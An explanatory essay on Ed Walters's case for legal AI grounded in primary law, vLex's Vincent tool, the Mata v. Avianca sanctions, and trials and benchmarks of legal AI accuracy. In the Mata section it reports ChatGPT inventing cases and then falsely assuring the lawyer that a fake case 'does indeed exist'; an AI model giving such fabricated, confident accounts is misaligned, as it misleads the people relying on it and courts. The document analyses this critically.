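# Ed Walters's case for legal AI grounded in primary law, and the evidence on vLex's Vincent

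## Ed Walters, vLex and how Vincent answers a legal question

Ed Walters is an American lawyer and legal publisher who argues that AI for lawyers should base its answers on primary law (statutes, regulations, constitutions and judicial decisions, as opposed to commentary on them) and link each answer to its sources. He practiced law at Covington & Burling in Washington and Brussels, and in 1999 he co-founded Fastcase, an online legal research company, with Phil Rosenthal. Fastcase merged with vLex, an international legal publisher, in April 2023, and Walters became vLex's chief strategy officer. Clio's *About Ed Walters* lists two courses he teaches, The Law of Robots at Georgetown and Generative AI in Legal Practice at the University of Chicago.

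Vincent AI, the product built on this idea, is a research assistant that searches vLex's library and writes a memo from the results. Walters has had a commercial interest in it throughout. He helped run vLex, which built and sold Vincent, and he now works for the company that bought vLex.

That company is Clio, whose software law firms use to manage billing, files and client matters. Clio announced the $1 billion purchase on June 30, 2025 and completed it in November, after Spanish regulators approved it, according to LawSites' *Clio Completes Historic $1 Billion vLex Acquisition* (2025). The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported in *Clio Reveals Leadership Roles for Former vLex Executives Following $1 Billion Acquisition* (2025) that Walters became Clio's vice president for legal innovation and strategy. Clio's biography of Walters still gave that title in May 2026.

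A library was a large part of what Clio bought. Fastcase absorbed a competitor, Casemaker, at the end of 2020, so the collection Clio now sells as Clio Library combines the holdings of three publishers. Such data is expensive. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a 2017 license under which ROSS Intelligence, a research startup, paid Casemaker $900,000 for its case law and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new decisions. Clio still sells and develops Vincent. It added Vincent to Clio Operate, a system for large law firms, in August 2026 (Clio, 2026), and *Clio Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) lists a connection to Outlook email on November 16.

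### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

The problem Walters wants primary law to solve became notorious through a lawsuit over an injured knee. Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck him on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives a passenger two years to sue. Mata first sued in July 2020, while Avianca was in bankruptcy and protected by an automatic stay (a freeze on lawsuits against a bankrupt company). That case was discontinued. According to his own filing in *Mata v Avianca* (2023), he sued again on February 2, 2022, after the airline had emerged from bankruptcy. This was almost two and a half years after the flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late.

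Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed authority for the argument that the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the time limit. His firm subscribed to Fastcase rather than its costlier rivals, Westlaw and LexisNexis. A billing error had cut off its access to federal cases, according to a court filing that Legal Dive quoted. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. The brief that his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on March 1, 2023 cited decisions that did not exist.

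The best-known episode of AI-invented law began with a gap in someone's access to Walters's database. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the invented cases. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found that the two opposing lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when doubts first arose. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

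ChatGPT can make up cases because it runs on a general-purpose language model, which is not designed for law and has no legal database behind it. The model generates text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the words so far. Training on a vast body of text sets the numbers that produce those likelihoods, but it doesn't give the model a file of decisions to consult. The form of a legal citation is so regular (two parties, a volume, an abbreviation for the series, a page, a court, a year) that a model can learn it from countless examples. But the link between a particular case name and its page may appear in the training text only a handful of times, or never. When a user requests a case for some proposition, the model can fill in the form with plausible parts, and nothing in the process checks the result against the published reports.

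Schwartz's chat log fits this account. His first prompt asked for an argument that bankruptcy tolls the time limit, and the reply contained no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up," as Castel put it. When Schwartz later asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist." That assurance was no more reliable than the citation because the same process produced both.

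People usually call this hallucination, meaning false AI output presented as fact. In law the word covers several kinds of error, and Castel's order contains an example of each.

An invented case is a decision that no court ever issued. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a volume and page number in the Federal Reporter, which belong to an unrelated case, and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. An invented quotation attributes made-up words to a real decision. The fake *Varghese* opinion quoted a passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention that does not appear in the Supreme Court decision it cited, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*. A misstated rule gets the law itself wrong, with or without a citation. ChatGPT's first reply to Schwartz said the answer depended on the country where the passenger sues, but courts have generally held that the treaty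 aims at a uniform limit. A misgrounded citation points to a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. The fake opinion cited *In re Rimstat*, a real appeals court decision about sanctions for attorney misconduct, on the bankruptcy stay, which that decision does not discuss.

Invented cases are easier to catch than misgrounded citations. Anyone who looks up *Varghese* finds nothing, as Schwartz did. The *Rimstat* citation leads to the right page and the right case name, so only someone who reads the case will see that it has nothing to do with the point. A good database therefore protects well against invented cases but much less against misgrounded citations.

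### From question to memo

vLex first used the name Vincent for a research assistant that it launched in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The generative version arrived in October 2023 as an invitation-only beta. Walters expected fewer than 20 law firms to take part, according to ABA Journal's *vLex releases new generative AI legal assistant*, and the tool covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Spain. It could answer a question, build an argument for or against a position, compare the law of several jurisdictions, or analyze a brief that the user uploaded.

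Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first searches a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. The answer is meant to be grounded, which means that its statements rest on the retrieved documents rather than on what the model learned in training. Walters and his colleague Damien Riehl demonstrated Vincent before its launch to LawSites, whose report describes the steps.

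Vincent begins by converting the question into a vector search of the vLex library. An ordinary keyword search looks for matching words, so a search for "extend the deadline" can miss an opinion that speaks only of "tolling the limitations period." Vector search tries to match meaning instead. A model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software turns the question into a vector too and retrieves the passages that lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a document's vector *d*:

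similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* · *d* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |*q*| and |*d*| are the lengths of the vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. In a toy case with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.9, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.99 to a passage at (0.8, 0.5), but only 0.50 to a passage at (0.1, 0.9). LawSites did not report which measure vLex used.

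Vincent then gives each source a percentage for how well it answers the question and shows only those above 70%. The percentage measures only relevance, so a source with a high percentage may still be wrong or no longer good law.

The language model uses these sources to write a memo with a one-paragraph summary, a longer discussion of the cases and legislation, and a section on implications and caveats. A panel beside the memo lists every source with a link, a summary, its percentage and the paragraph most relevant to the question. If the user unchecks a source, Vincent reruns the analysis without it. Walters called this "glass box" AI and said that confining the answer to the listed results "solves the hallucination problem." He told ABA Journal that the tool would report that it had no answer if the library did not contain one.

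The beta also included Cert, a citator, or tool that shows how later decisions treated a case. Lawyers need one because a real, accurately quoted case may no longer have legal force. Cert came from Judicata, a company that Fastcase acquired in 2020, and it attached warnings to cases, such as "overruled" or "distinguished" (a later court found the case different enough not to follow it). At launch it worked only for certain states.

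### Schwartz's question as an example

The issue in *Mata* makes a good test of these steps. The illustration below combines the launch description of Vincent with real decisions and is not a recorded output.

Suppose a lawyer in New York asks whether an airline's bankruptcy extends the two-year limit for a passenger's injury claim under the Montreal Convention. The vector search should find *Ireland v. AMR Corporation* (2014), which addresses that question. Judge Allyne Ross dismissed the claim of a man whose American Airlines flight had run off a runway in Jamaica, because he sued almost three years later and the airline's bankruptcy had not extended his time. The search should also find decisions that Ross discussed, including *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines* (1998), from the federal appeals court that covers New York, and *New Pentax Film v. Trans World Airlines* (1996), from a trial court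 there. Assume that all of these score above 70%. *Rimstat*, which involved attorney misconduct, should score below that threshold and be dropped from the results.

*Ireland* and *New Pentax* use nearly the same vocabulary but reach opposite results, so a similarity search will probably rank both high. The language model then has to distinguish between them when it writes. A good memo would open with the answer, which in New York's federal courts is probably no. *Fishman* treats the two-year period as a "condition precedent to suit," a requirement for having a claim at all, and holds that the period cannot be tolled. Ross saw no reason to make an exception for bankruptcy.

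The memo should then present the opposing view from *New Pentax*, which held that section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code gives a claimant until 30 days after notice that the stay has ended to sue. The court relied partly on the Code being newer than the Warsaw Convention, the treaty then in force, but Ross pointed out that the Montreal Convention is newer than the Code. The caveats should mention that even under *New Pentax*, Mata's claim would be timely only if he had sued within those 30 days.

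If the lawyer unchecks *Ireland* and *Fishman* and runs the analysis again, the new memo might well conclude that bankruptcy does extend the deadline. That advice would be bad, even though every case in the memo would exist and every link would work. A lawyer can use the same control to discard inconvenient cases as well as irrelevant ones. Cert might not have helped either. Its coverage was limited in 2023, so a missing warning could mean that it did not yet cover the court.

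Walters told ABA Journal that a search in Vincent would have given Schwartz "the answer that he was looking for, supported by actual cases." Vincent would plausibly have found actual cases, but a tool that worked properly would not have given Schwartz the answer he wanted. He was looking for authority that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and according to the summary in LexPlug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel held that it does not.

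### Later versions

Vincent soon did more than run one search and write one memo. A 2024 upgrade took it from four workflows to twelve, according to ABA Journal's *AI-enabled workflow platform Vincent AI expands capabilities*. The upgrade added contract work, follow-up questions and Collections, which are sets of a firm's own documents. Walters showed the magazine how Vincent identified an uploaded file as a purchase agreement and suggested what to do with it.

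In spring 2025 vLex added what it calls an agentic engine, which breaks a complex task into steps and selects a tool for each. According to vLex's *Product Updates & Release Notes* (2026), since April 2026 a user can ask for a whole defense strategy, and Vincent plans the work, does the research and drafts the result in a single pass. This saves the lawyer a lot of prompting, but it also creates more opportunities for error, because a case the software misreads early can shape everything it drafts afterwards. The underlying models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also keep changing, so a test of Vincent from early 2025 measured a different product from the one Clio sells now.

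Authority Match, also added in April 2026, compares the citations in Vincent's document analyses with the library and marks each one "Matched" or "No Match." Such a check would have caught *Varghese* but passed *Rimstat*, because any good law library includes that case.

Vincent now draws on a wider range of material. Walters said in Artificial Lawyer's *Ed Walters on Clio's AI Capabilities After the vLex Deal* (2026) that it uses the client's matter, including emails, court filings and billing guidelines, as well as the law. In May 2026 vLex added a search of the open web. Vincent searches vLex's own library first and labels web sources separately, and a user or a firm can switch web search off. Walters told LawSites in October 2023 that answers "can only come from this list of results" from that library, which is no longer true when web search is on.

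## Walters's argument and how his accuracy claims changed

Walters made his core argument before the generative version of Vincent existed. In an interview with Legal Talk Network (2023), published a week after Castel's sanctions order, he said Schwartz's "original sin" was using the wrong tool. A language model, he said, is good at producing plausible text but unsuited to questions that have a correct answer. He had recently asked ChatGPT to alphabetize a list of books. It put a title beginning with M after the Zs, and when he asked why, its answer was that M is the last letter of the alphabet.

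Walters did not object to language models themselves. Docket Alarm, a Fastcase service that collects court filings, was already using GPT-3.5 to summarize them, and Walters called the summaries reliable because the model only had to condense a document it was given. Vincent applies the same idea to a set of search results. However, a summary of even one real document can omit an important exception.

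The other half of the argument is commercial. Walters expected so many models to appear that they would become a commodity, while legal data of proven origin would not. He said the same to the legal research blogger O'Grady in April 2024, and again in March 2025 on a podcast that LegalTech Monitor published. By then vLex was testing rival models against each other, and he doubted that choosing one over another would set a product apart. He said the database was different because Fastcase and vLex had spent about 25 years building it.

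Walters argues that a legal AI should draw its answers from primary law and let the lawyer see where they came from. He called this a "glass box" in 2023. In October 2025, he told Legal Talk Network (2025) that the list of sources works like the ingredients label on packaged food, and that lawyers should read it critically and discard what they don't want. This is the strongest part of his argument because, even when the model is wrong, a lawyer can check its statement much faster with the case open beside it.

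### Training on law and looking it up

In 2023 Walters did not clearly separate using a law library to train AI models from using it to supply sources for their drafts. When Fastcase and vLex merged that April, he called the combined collection "the ultimate training data set for legal AI," as LawSites reported. In June he said AI tools would be only as good as their training data. He looked forward to models trained on opinions and statutes instead of Reddit comments that would write first drafts with links to real sources.

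Training on law changes the model itself, but the model then generates answers without retrieving any of the text it was trained on. Its answers would probably draw on more law and sound more like a judge's writing. It would still assemble citations from likely parts, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*, and it would have no information about decisions issued after its training ended.

Retrieval gives the model passages to work with when a question comes in, without changing the model itself. A new decision can be added to the library overnight, the software can show which passages it supplied, and a lawyer can remove one and try again. Everything Walters says about links and glass boxes is about retrieval, which is how Vincent worked when it launched.

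Walters still blurs the data a model is trained on with the data it can search. In *Context is More Important than Compute for Legal AI*, Walters (2026) contrasts AI "built on structured legal data" with AI "trained on generic internet data," and writes that the second kind cannot reliably tell a majority opinion from a dissent, however sophisticated the model. But Vincent itself runs on general-purpose models, which were trained on that sort of broad data. A fair comparison would test one model with vLex's library, then with a free collection of cases, then with an ordinary web search. The essay, which Clio sponsored, contains no such test.

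### From "solves" to "first draft"

In the June 2023 interview, Walters was hopeful but fairly careful. He described a process in vLex's labs that compared a model's citations and quotations with real ones, and he thought it could lead to research memos without the risk of hallucination. But he said the last step was something like a citator for language models, which he did not think really existed yet. He expected such checkers to be relatively common in five years.

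Four months later, Walters told LawSites that Vincent's design "solves the hallucination problem," and vLex promised "no hallucinations" in material that ABA Journal quoted. His reason was that answers could only come from the retrieved results; he did not cite the checker from the labs. At the same demonstration, his colleague Riehl said that "the name of the game is trust but verify," which is hard to reconcile with Walters's claim that the problem was solved.

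By March 2025 Walters was saying that Vincent gave "first draft answers, not last draft answers." He compared it to a superstar associate whose research a lawyer must still check by reading the cases, and he hoped for an "80% answer" within the first ten minutes of an engagement. He had already talked about verifiable first drafts in June 2023, but he had since stopped using the word "solves."

Walters's later statements put more weight on the lawyer's ability to check the output. In October 2025, he said users could trust Vincent's results because it transparently grounds them in cases and statutes. In January 2026, he told Artificial Lawyer that even the best grounded systems are limited to the law itself, and gave this as his reason for adding the client's files. In his February 2026 essay, he wrote that grounding in law "will not be enough," that firms will want an audit trail, and that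 human verification will remain a requirement. He did not retract the 2023 claim or give an error rate in any of these statements.

Clio's advertising makes bolder claims about Vincent than Walters, its vice president, does. A menu on Clio's *Ethics & Governance* page describes Vincent as delivering "cited, court-ready answers," while the same page lists Walters's essay on why humans must verify such answers.

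### What vendors' websites promised

Other companies changed their claims in similar ways. Damien Charlotin, who created a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), checked archived web pages to see what vendors had promised. He suspected that they had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations and then quietly backed away. His review, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026), only partly confirmed this. Most vendors had overclaimed, but the main ones had been more cautious than he expected.

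His most striking example was LexisNexis. In spring 2024 one of its executives published a blog post about "hallucination-free" linked citations, but the title at the same web address now describes them as "trustworthy." Even in the original post, the executive wrote that the company was not promising perfection. A lawyer who quoted the promise in a US case was later fined $3,500. Casetext, which developed the CoCounsel assistant, had said flatly that its product did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, reassured customers about its own Westlaw tool but also told them to check the sources. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, a legal AI startup, had ever promised output without hallucinations, and Harvey published figures on its own error rate.

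Until mid-2024, vLex claimed on its main page for Vincent, under the heading "Safeguarding against hallucination," that the tool's sources would "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced." The company then rewrote the text around "trust but verify," which Charlotin considers much easier to defend. Some ambiguity remained because a vLex blog post from February 2025 still contrasted Vincent with general-purpose tools "prone to hallucination."

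The old web page was more careful than Walters. It promised that the cases would be real, which retrieval can come close to ensuring, but his phrase "solves the hallucination problem" also covers misstated rules and misgrounded citations. Charlotin looked only at written marketing he could find online, and he warns that salespeople may have been more optimistic in person. His account of vLex omits both the "no hallucinations" promise and Riehl's "trust but verify," which date from the same month in 2023. Together, they suggest that vLex sent two messages from the start and later dropped the bolder one, more than that it changed its position in 2024.

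### What a list of real sources leaves open

The weak point in Walters's 2023 reasoning is that the model can still write a sentence that none of the retrieved documents supports. Retrieval limits only which sources the model receives and the lawyer sees.

The search can also miss the controlling case if it uses unusual vocabulary or scores just below the cutoff. The model then writes its memo without that case, and the advice may be wrong even if every sentence is faithful to its source. The source panel won't reveal the gap, because it lists only cases the search found. Retrieving more text won't necessarily help. LexisNexis, which competes with Clio and sells its own database, points out that a model given too much material can miss the controlling authority, while one given too little can miss the facts that make a case relevant.

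Dissents are a particular hazard because a dissenting judge discusses the same question as the majority, in the same document, and may state the losing rule more clearly than the majority states the winning one. The passage may therefore rank highly in a vector search, and a model that receives it without a label may report it as the holding. Overruled cases cause a similar problem because the text of the opinion does not change, and the fact that it is no longer law appears in another document, perhaps decades later.

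A model also generates quotations the same way it generates other text, so even with the real passage available, it can change "may" to "must" or end the quotation just before an exception. Ordinary software can catch these errors by comparing the quotation with the source character by character, much as vLex's lab process was meant to do.

That comparison won't catch a misgrounded citation. For example, a court might assume, without deciding, that a notice was valid, and the memo might cite the case as holding that it was. A second model could do a first check for such errors, but it could make the same mistake.

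Small error rates add up over a whole memo. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a memo makes ten statements and that each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one memo in four would therefore contain at least one error. For the whole memo to be right 97% of the time, each statement would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Errors in real memos are probably not independent, since a model that misreads the leading case may get four statements wrong at once. At the same average error rate, fewer memos would then contain errors, but each flawed memo would contain more of them. The lawyer would still have to check all ten statements because they wouldn't know which were wrong.

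Better models change these numbers considerably. In his LLRX review, Charlotin says both legal tools and off-the-shelf models have improved greatly, though he rejects the idea that any method eliminates hallucinations. He adds, half-jokingly, that anyone relying on a probabilistic model is "getting lucky" even if it is right 99.9% of the time. At that rate, a ten-statement memo would be error-free 99% of the time.

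### The last 15%

Walters answered part of this in the March 2025 interview, when the hosts asked about "deep research" tools, general-purpose AI products that search the web at length and seemed to do well on legal questions without a paid database. He said he used them all the time and found them amazing. But they relied on public collections such as Justia, and he asked where their citator was and how they told a majority opinion from a dissent. In some Supreme Court cases, only certain parts of an opinion have majority support, so even the right document contains passages that are not governing law. He said language models could do the first 85% of this sorting fairly easily, but "the last 15% matters" to lawyers and requires custom-built tools. Cert, he said, took roughly four years and $5 million.

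This reply works well for dissents and overruled cases if the labels are correct and reach the model with the text. It doesn't help when the search misses a case or the model overstates one. The years and dollars measure effort, and Walters gave no error rate for Cert. His 85% was a rough estimate for the models of early 2025, so the share that needs special tools may well have shrunk.

It is unclear whether the data gives Clio a lasting advantage. Walters told O'Grady that nobody could produce a citator "by just throwing money at the problem." Five million dollars is small beside the $1 billion that Clio paid for vLex, so if he is right, the obstacle must be time and skill. In September 2026 Filevine, another legal technology company, launched a citator built with AI. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, reported that Filevine's chief executive claimed it performs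 at least as well as the leading citators from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. That claim is weak evidence of quality, but the launch suggests that citators are becoming easier to build.

Investors have also had doubts. Hill (2026) reported that the share prices of Clio's publicly traded rivals fell sharply after Anthropic launched a legal plug-in for its Claude models. Walters told her that to a language model "it's all just text," and that a model that can write a memo can't necessarily curate a legal database. Hill thought data was becoming somewhat less exclusive.

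In 2023 Walters treated well-kept law as the scarce resource, but by 2026 he was emphasizing law combined with a firm's own emails, files and billing rules. He told Hill that Clio had something like "three and a half" defenses against competitors, including the research database, the record of how work moves through a law firm, and years of tagged court dockets. "Context is the real moat," he said. That may be a sound business, and the added context could make a memo fit the client's problem better, but it won't correct a misreading of a case.

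Walters also allowed for an exception to his commodity argument. In March 2025 he predicted that models would either level off or "go completely vertical." He doubted that artificial general intelligence would arrive within four years, but said that if it did, "all bets are off."

### The answer Schwartz was looking for

Walters was wrong to claim that Vincent could have given Schwartz the answer he was looking for. The law did not support that answer, so better data would not have helped. Castel held that Mata's time to sue had expired on August 28, 2021, more than five months before Mata filed his second suit. Castel dismissed that suit, according to Law360's *Attorneys Sanctioned For Filing Brief With Fake Lawsuits Generated By ChatGPT* (2023).

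Schwartz had a little support available in *New Pentax*, the 1996 decision that went the other way. Vincent's argument-building tool might have found it, and Schwartz could then have made an honest but weak argument and probably lost.

Schwartz did check some of ChatGPT's work on Fastcase, Walters's database. He testified that he had confirmed two of the cases there. Castel does not identify the two, but he found that the real decisions in the brief, with one exception and one partial exception, did not support the points Schwartz cited them for. Finding a case in the database showed only that it existed. The firm later told the court that it had bought a fuller Fastcase subscription. Walters's comment from June 2023 fits these facts better than his October claim. He said in June that even using the wrong tool would have been no problem if Schwartz had then read the cases.

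## Controlled tests of Vincent and similar tools

The most direct evidence on Vincent comes from a randomized trial with 127 students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared the students' work using Vincent, OpenAI's o1-preview and no AI. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a general-purpose model that works through a problem before it answers, with no legal library attached. The two law schools and two law firms paid for the trial. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their products but did not fund the research.

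In October 2024 the students worked on six assignments of the kind a new associate gets: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a letter about a covenant not to compete. A computer sorted them into three groups and the tools rotated among the groups, so each student did two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two unaided. Graders who did not know which tool a student had used gave each piece 1 to 7 points for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The students reported their own times. The researchers didn't register the trial until December, after it had ended, so the registration (Barry and colleagues, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, 2024) can't show that they chose their measures in advance.

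The first results appeared in a draft in March 2025. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reported that Vincent raised the overall quality of the work by about 8% to 15% and o1-preview by 10% to 28%, each on four of the six assignments. Neither tool improved the students' work on the nondisclosure agreement. With Vincent, the students mostly wrote more clearly and organized their work better. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reported that Vincent did not reliably make their work more accurate and made it less accurate on one assignment. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments.

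The productivity gains are much larger, and they differ between versions of the paper. The draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported gains of 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The published abstract gives a single range for the two tools, 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. Productivity here means the average grade divided by the minutes spent. A student who earns a 5 in 100 minutes gets 0.05 points per minute, and one who earns a 4 in 50 minutes gets 0.08. By this measure, the second student is 60% more productive despite the lower grade. The time savings are easier to interpret, and ranged from 14% to 37% with Vincent on five assignments.

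The trial is not a clean test of Walters's thesis, because it compared a law library attached to one model with a newer model that had no library. Vincent then ran on GPT-4o, an older kind of model, and the newer model produced larger gains in quality. No group used GPT-4o alone, so the trial can't show how much of Vincent's effect came from the library, how much from its ready-made prompts and how much from the model. Schwarcz and colleagues thought that combining the two approaches might work better than either, and Vincent has since moved in that direction with later models. The article was published in 2026 but tested the 2024 product, and no newer controlled test of Vincent seems to have appeared.

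### Three hallucinations against four

The draft reports 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent, 4 in the work done without AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. Since 127 students did two assignments in each condition, each count comes from at most 254 pieces of work. If no piece contained more than one hallucination, hallucinations appeared in about 1.2% of the pieces done with Vincent, 1.6% of those done without AI and 4.3% of those done with o1-preview.

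vLex announced the results in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) under a headline saying that Vincent created far fewer hallucinations than o1-preview "and even fewer than humans." A difference of one can't support the second half of that claim. Suppose that using Vincent made no difference, so that each of the seven errors was equally likely to turn up in either set of work. The split would then be like seven coin tosses, and seven tosses produce three heads or fewer exactly half the time. Vincent would "beat" the unaided students in every second trial by luck alone.

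The gap between 3 and 11 is better evidence. Fourteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 6% of the time. That suggests a real difference, though a few careless students who each made several errors could account for much of it.

The headline also misdescribes what the researchers counted. They graded the students' finished work, not Vincent's raw output. A student might have checked a cited case and removed it because it was wrong, or added a mistake that Vincent never made. The right comparison is between people who used Vincent and people who didn't. Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025), from Michigan's law school, says more cautiously that the number of hallucinations with Vincent was about the same as for human researchers.

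Walters said the results added proof that Vincent's "transparency safeguards protect users from hallucinated sources." The safeguards may well do so, but the trial could not test this because no group used Vincent without its list of sources. An undated product description on G2's *Vincent AI Reviews* contains a stronger claim, that Vincent has "3.67 times more reliability" than leading language models. That figure is 11 divided by 3, and it rests on a comparison with a single rival model, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

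Clio has become more careful in its claims. In its 2026 article *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, it writes that Vincent improved the students' work without raising hallucination rates above those of students working unaided. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because there were so few errors that the true rate with Vincent could easily be twice or half the unaided rate. Clio also concedes in the article that retrieval "doesn't eliminate hallucinations," which is hard to reconcile with what Walters told LawSites in 2023.

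### The Vals benchmark

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published its first legal benchmark in February 2025. Law firms supplied questions and model answers, and Vals broke each answer into separate checks, such as whether a summary mentioned a particular filing requirement. A language model marked most of the checks as passed or failed, and Vals reviewed the failures a second time. The lawyer baseline is the score of independent lawyers who did the same tasks, thinking they were ordinary client work. The table gives the scores in percent.

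| Task | Vincent | Lawyer baseline | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 72.7 ± 5.1 | 70.1 ± 5.2 | 94.8 (Harvey) |
| Data extraction | 69.2 ± 3.2 | 71.1 ± 3.2 | 75.1 (Harvey) |
| Transcript analysis | 64.8 ± 6.5 | 53.7 ± 6.8 | 77.8 (Harvey) |
| Summarizing | 58.9 ± 3.5 | 50.3 ± 3.6 | 77.2 (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 53.6 ± 6.0 | 79.7 ± 4.8 | 65.0 (Harvey) |

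vLex said in *Vincent AI Meets or Exceeds Human Benchmarks in Legal GenAI Benchmarking Study* (2025) that Vincent finished "ahead or within the margin of error" of the lawyers on four out of five tasks. It scored higher on three. The fourth is data extraction, where it was 1.9 points behind. But if a gap that small counts as a tie, Vincent's lead of 2.6 points on document questions is a tie as well.

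In fact the margins are too wide for most of these comparisons. Each is one standard error, which for a share *p* of *n* checks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 77 checks, a score of 72.7% on the document questions has a standard error of √(0.727 × 0.273 / 77), or about 5.1 points. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. For transcripts, Vincent led by 11.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(6.5² + 6.8²), or about 9.4 points. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. By that rough standard, the only clear difference between Vincent and the lawyers is in redlining, where the lawyers did much better.

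Vincent scored lowest of the AI tools on four of the five tasks, though on two of those its only competitor was Harvey. On the fifth, data extraction, it beat one rival, Oliver, from the startup Vecflow. Some of these scores may be unfair to Vincent. For redlining, Vals tested Vincent's open-ended assistant instead of the feature built for the job. Vincent also lost points for declining to answer when its database did not contain enough information, which Vals considered better than making something up. Walters had promised that behavior in 2023, so this is a small point in favor of the design.

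Vincent was also the only tool to find all five lawyers when asked how many represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she gave testimony. The question required close reading because the opening pages of the transcript list three lawyers for Holmes and two for the company, but the company's lawyers say on page 14 that they represent her too.

Vincent was scored on five tasks, but Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that it took part in seven. vLex did sign up for seven, which is probably where the number came from. Six were in the report, and Vals saved the seventh, legal research, for a separate study. vLex then withdrew from one of the six, building chronologies. Vals let every vendor withdraw from any task before publication, so the published results may overstate how well the tools perform.

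Walters noted that the summarizing tasks did not draw on vLex's legal database. The other four tasks also used documents or clauses supplied with the question. The benchmark measured how well Vincent handles a text it is given, but did not test whether a library of primary law makes its answers more accurate.

### Three questions from the librarians

Three law librarians ran a very small test of legal research at a meeting in Southern California in February 2025. They compared the answers of Vincent, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw Precision AI to three questions about California and federal law. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reported that all three tools answered two of the questions correctly. The librarians praised the depth of Vincent's answers and the option to remove a source and rerun the analysis.

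The remaining question was whether employees can sue under California's recent law on leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis and Westlaw found no such right. Vincent found one, with the help of a regulation the others had missed. Walters told Artificial Lawyer in *vLex Does Well At 'AI Smackdown' + Ed Walters Interview* (2025) that the regulation "changed the answer completely." The find also impressed the librarian Mark Gediman, but he said it did not mean Vincent was right and the others wrong, and he called the tools "a starting point, not an ending point." The panel thought Vincent's reading of the statute rested on an arguable assumption, which a lawyer would want to settle before filing suit.

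In March 2025 Walters grouped this comparison with the trial and the Vals benchmark, and called the trial "the third study in a row" to show that Vincent was "ready for primetime." The three studies show that Vincent was useful, but apart from the librarians' three questions, they didn't measure how often its answers to research questions were wrong.

### The Stanford study of rival tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of three competing products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They did not test Vincent. They ran their queries between March and May 2024, and the products have changed since, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

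The researchers, most of them at Stanford, put together 202 queries and registered them before testing. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for instance because a court had overruled the leading case. Thirty asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

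The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted correct answers without citations as incomplete. This standard is sensible, and stricter than the one the vendors' advertising suggested. Under that looser standard, the researchers noted, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would have a perfect record.

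Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the queries and answered 65% of them accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on about 42%. Its answers were the longest, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one query in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search.

Many of the wrong answers cited real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it produced a real case by another judge. The tool also presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, two years after the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, and cited a later case that no court had overturned. Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it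 was.

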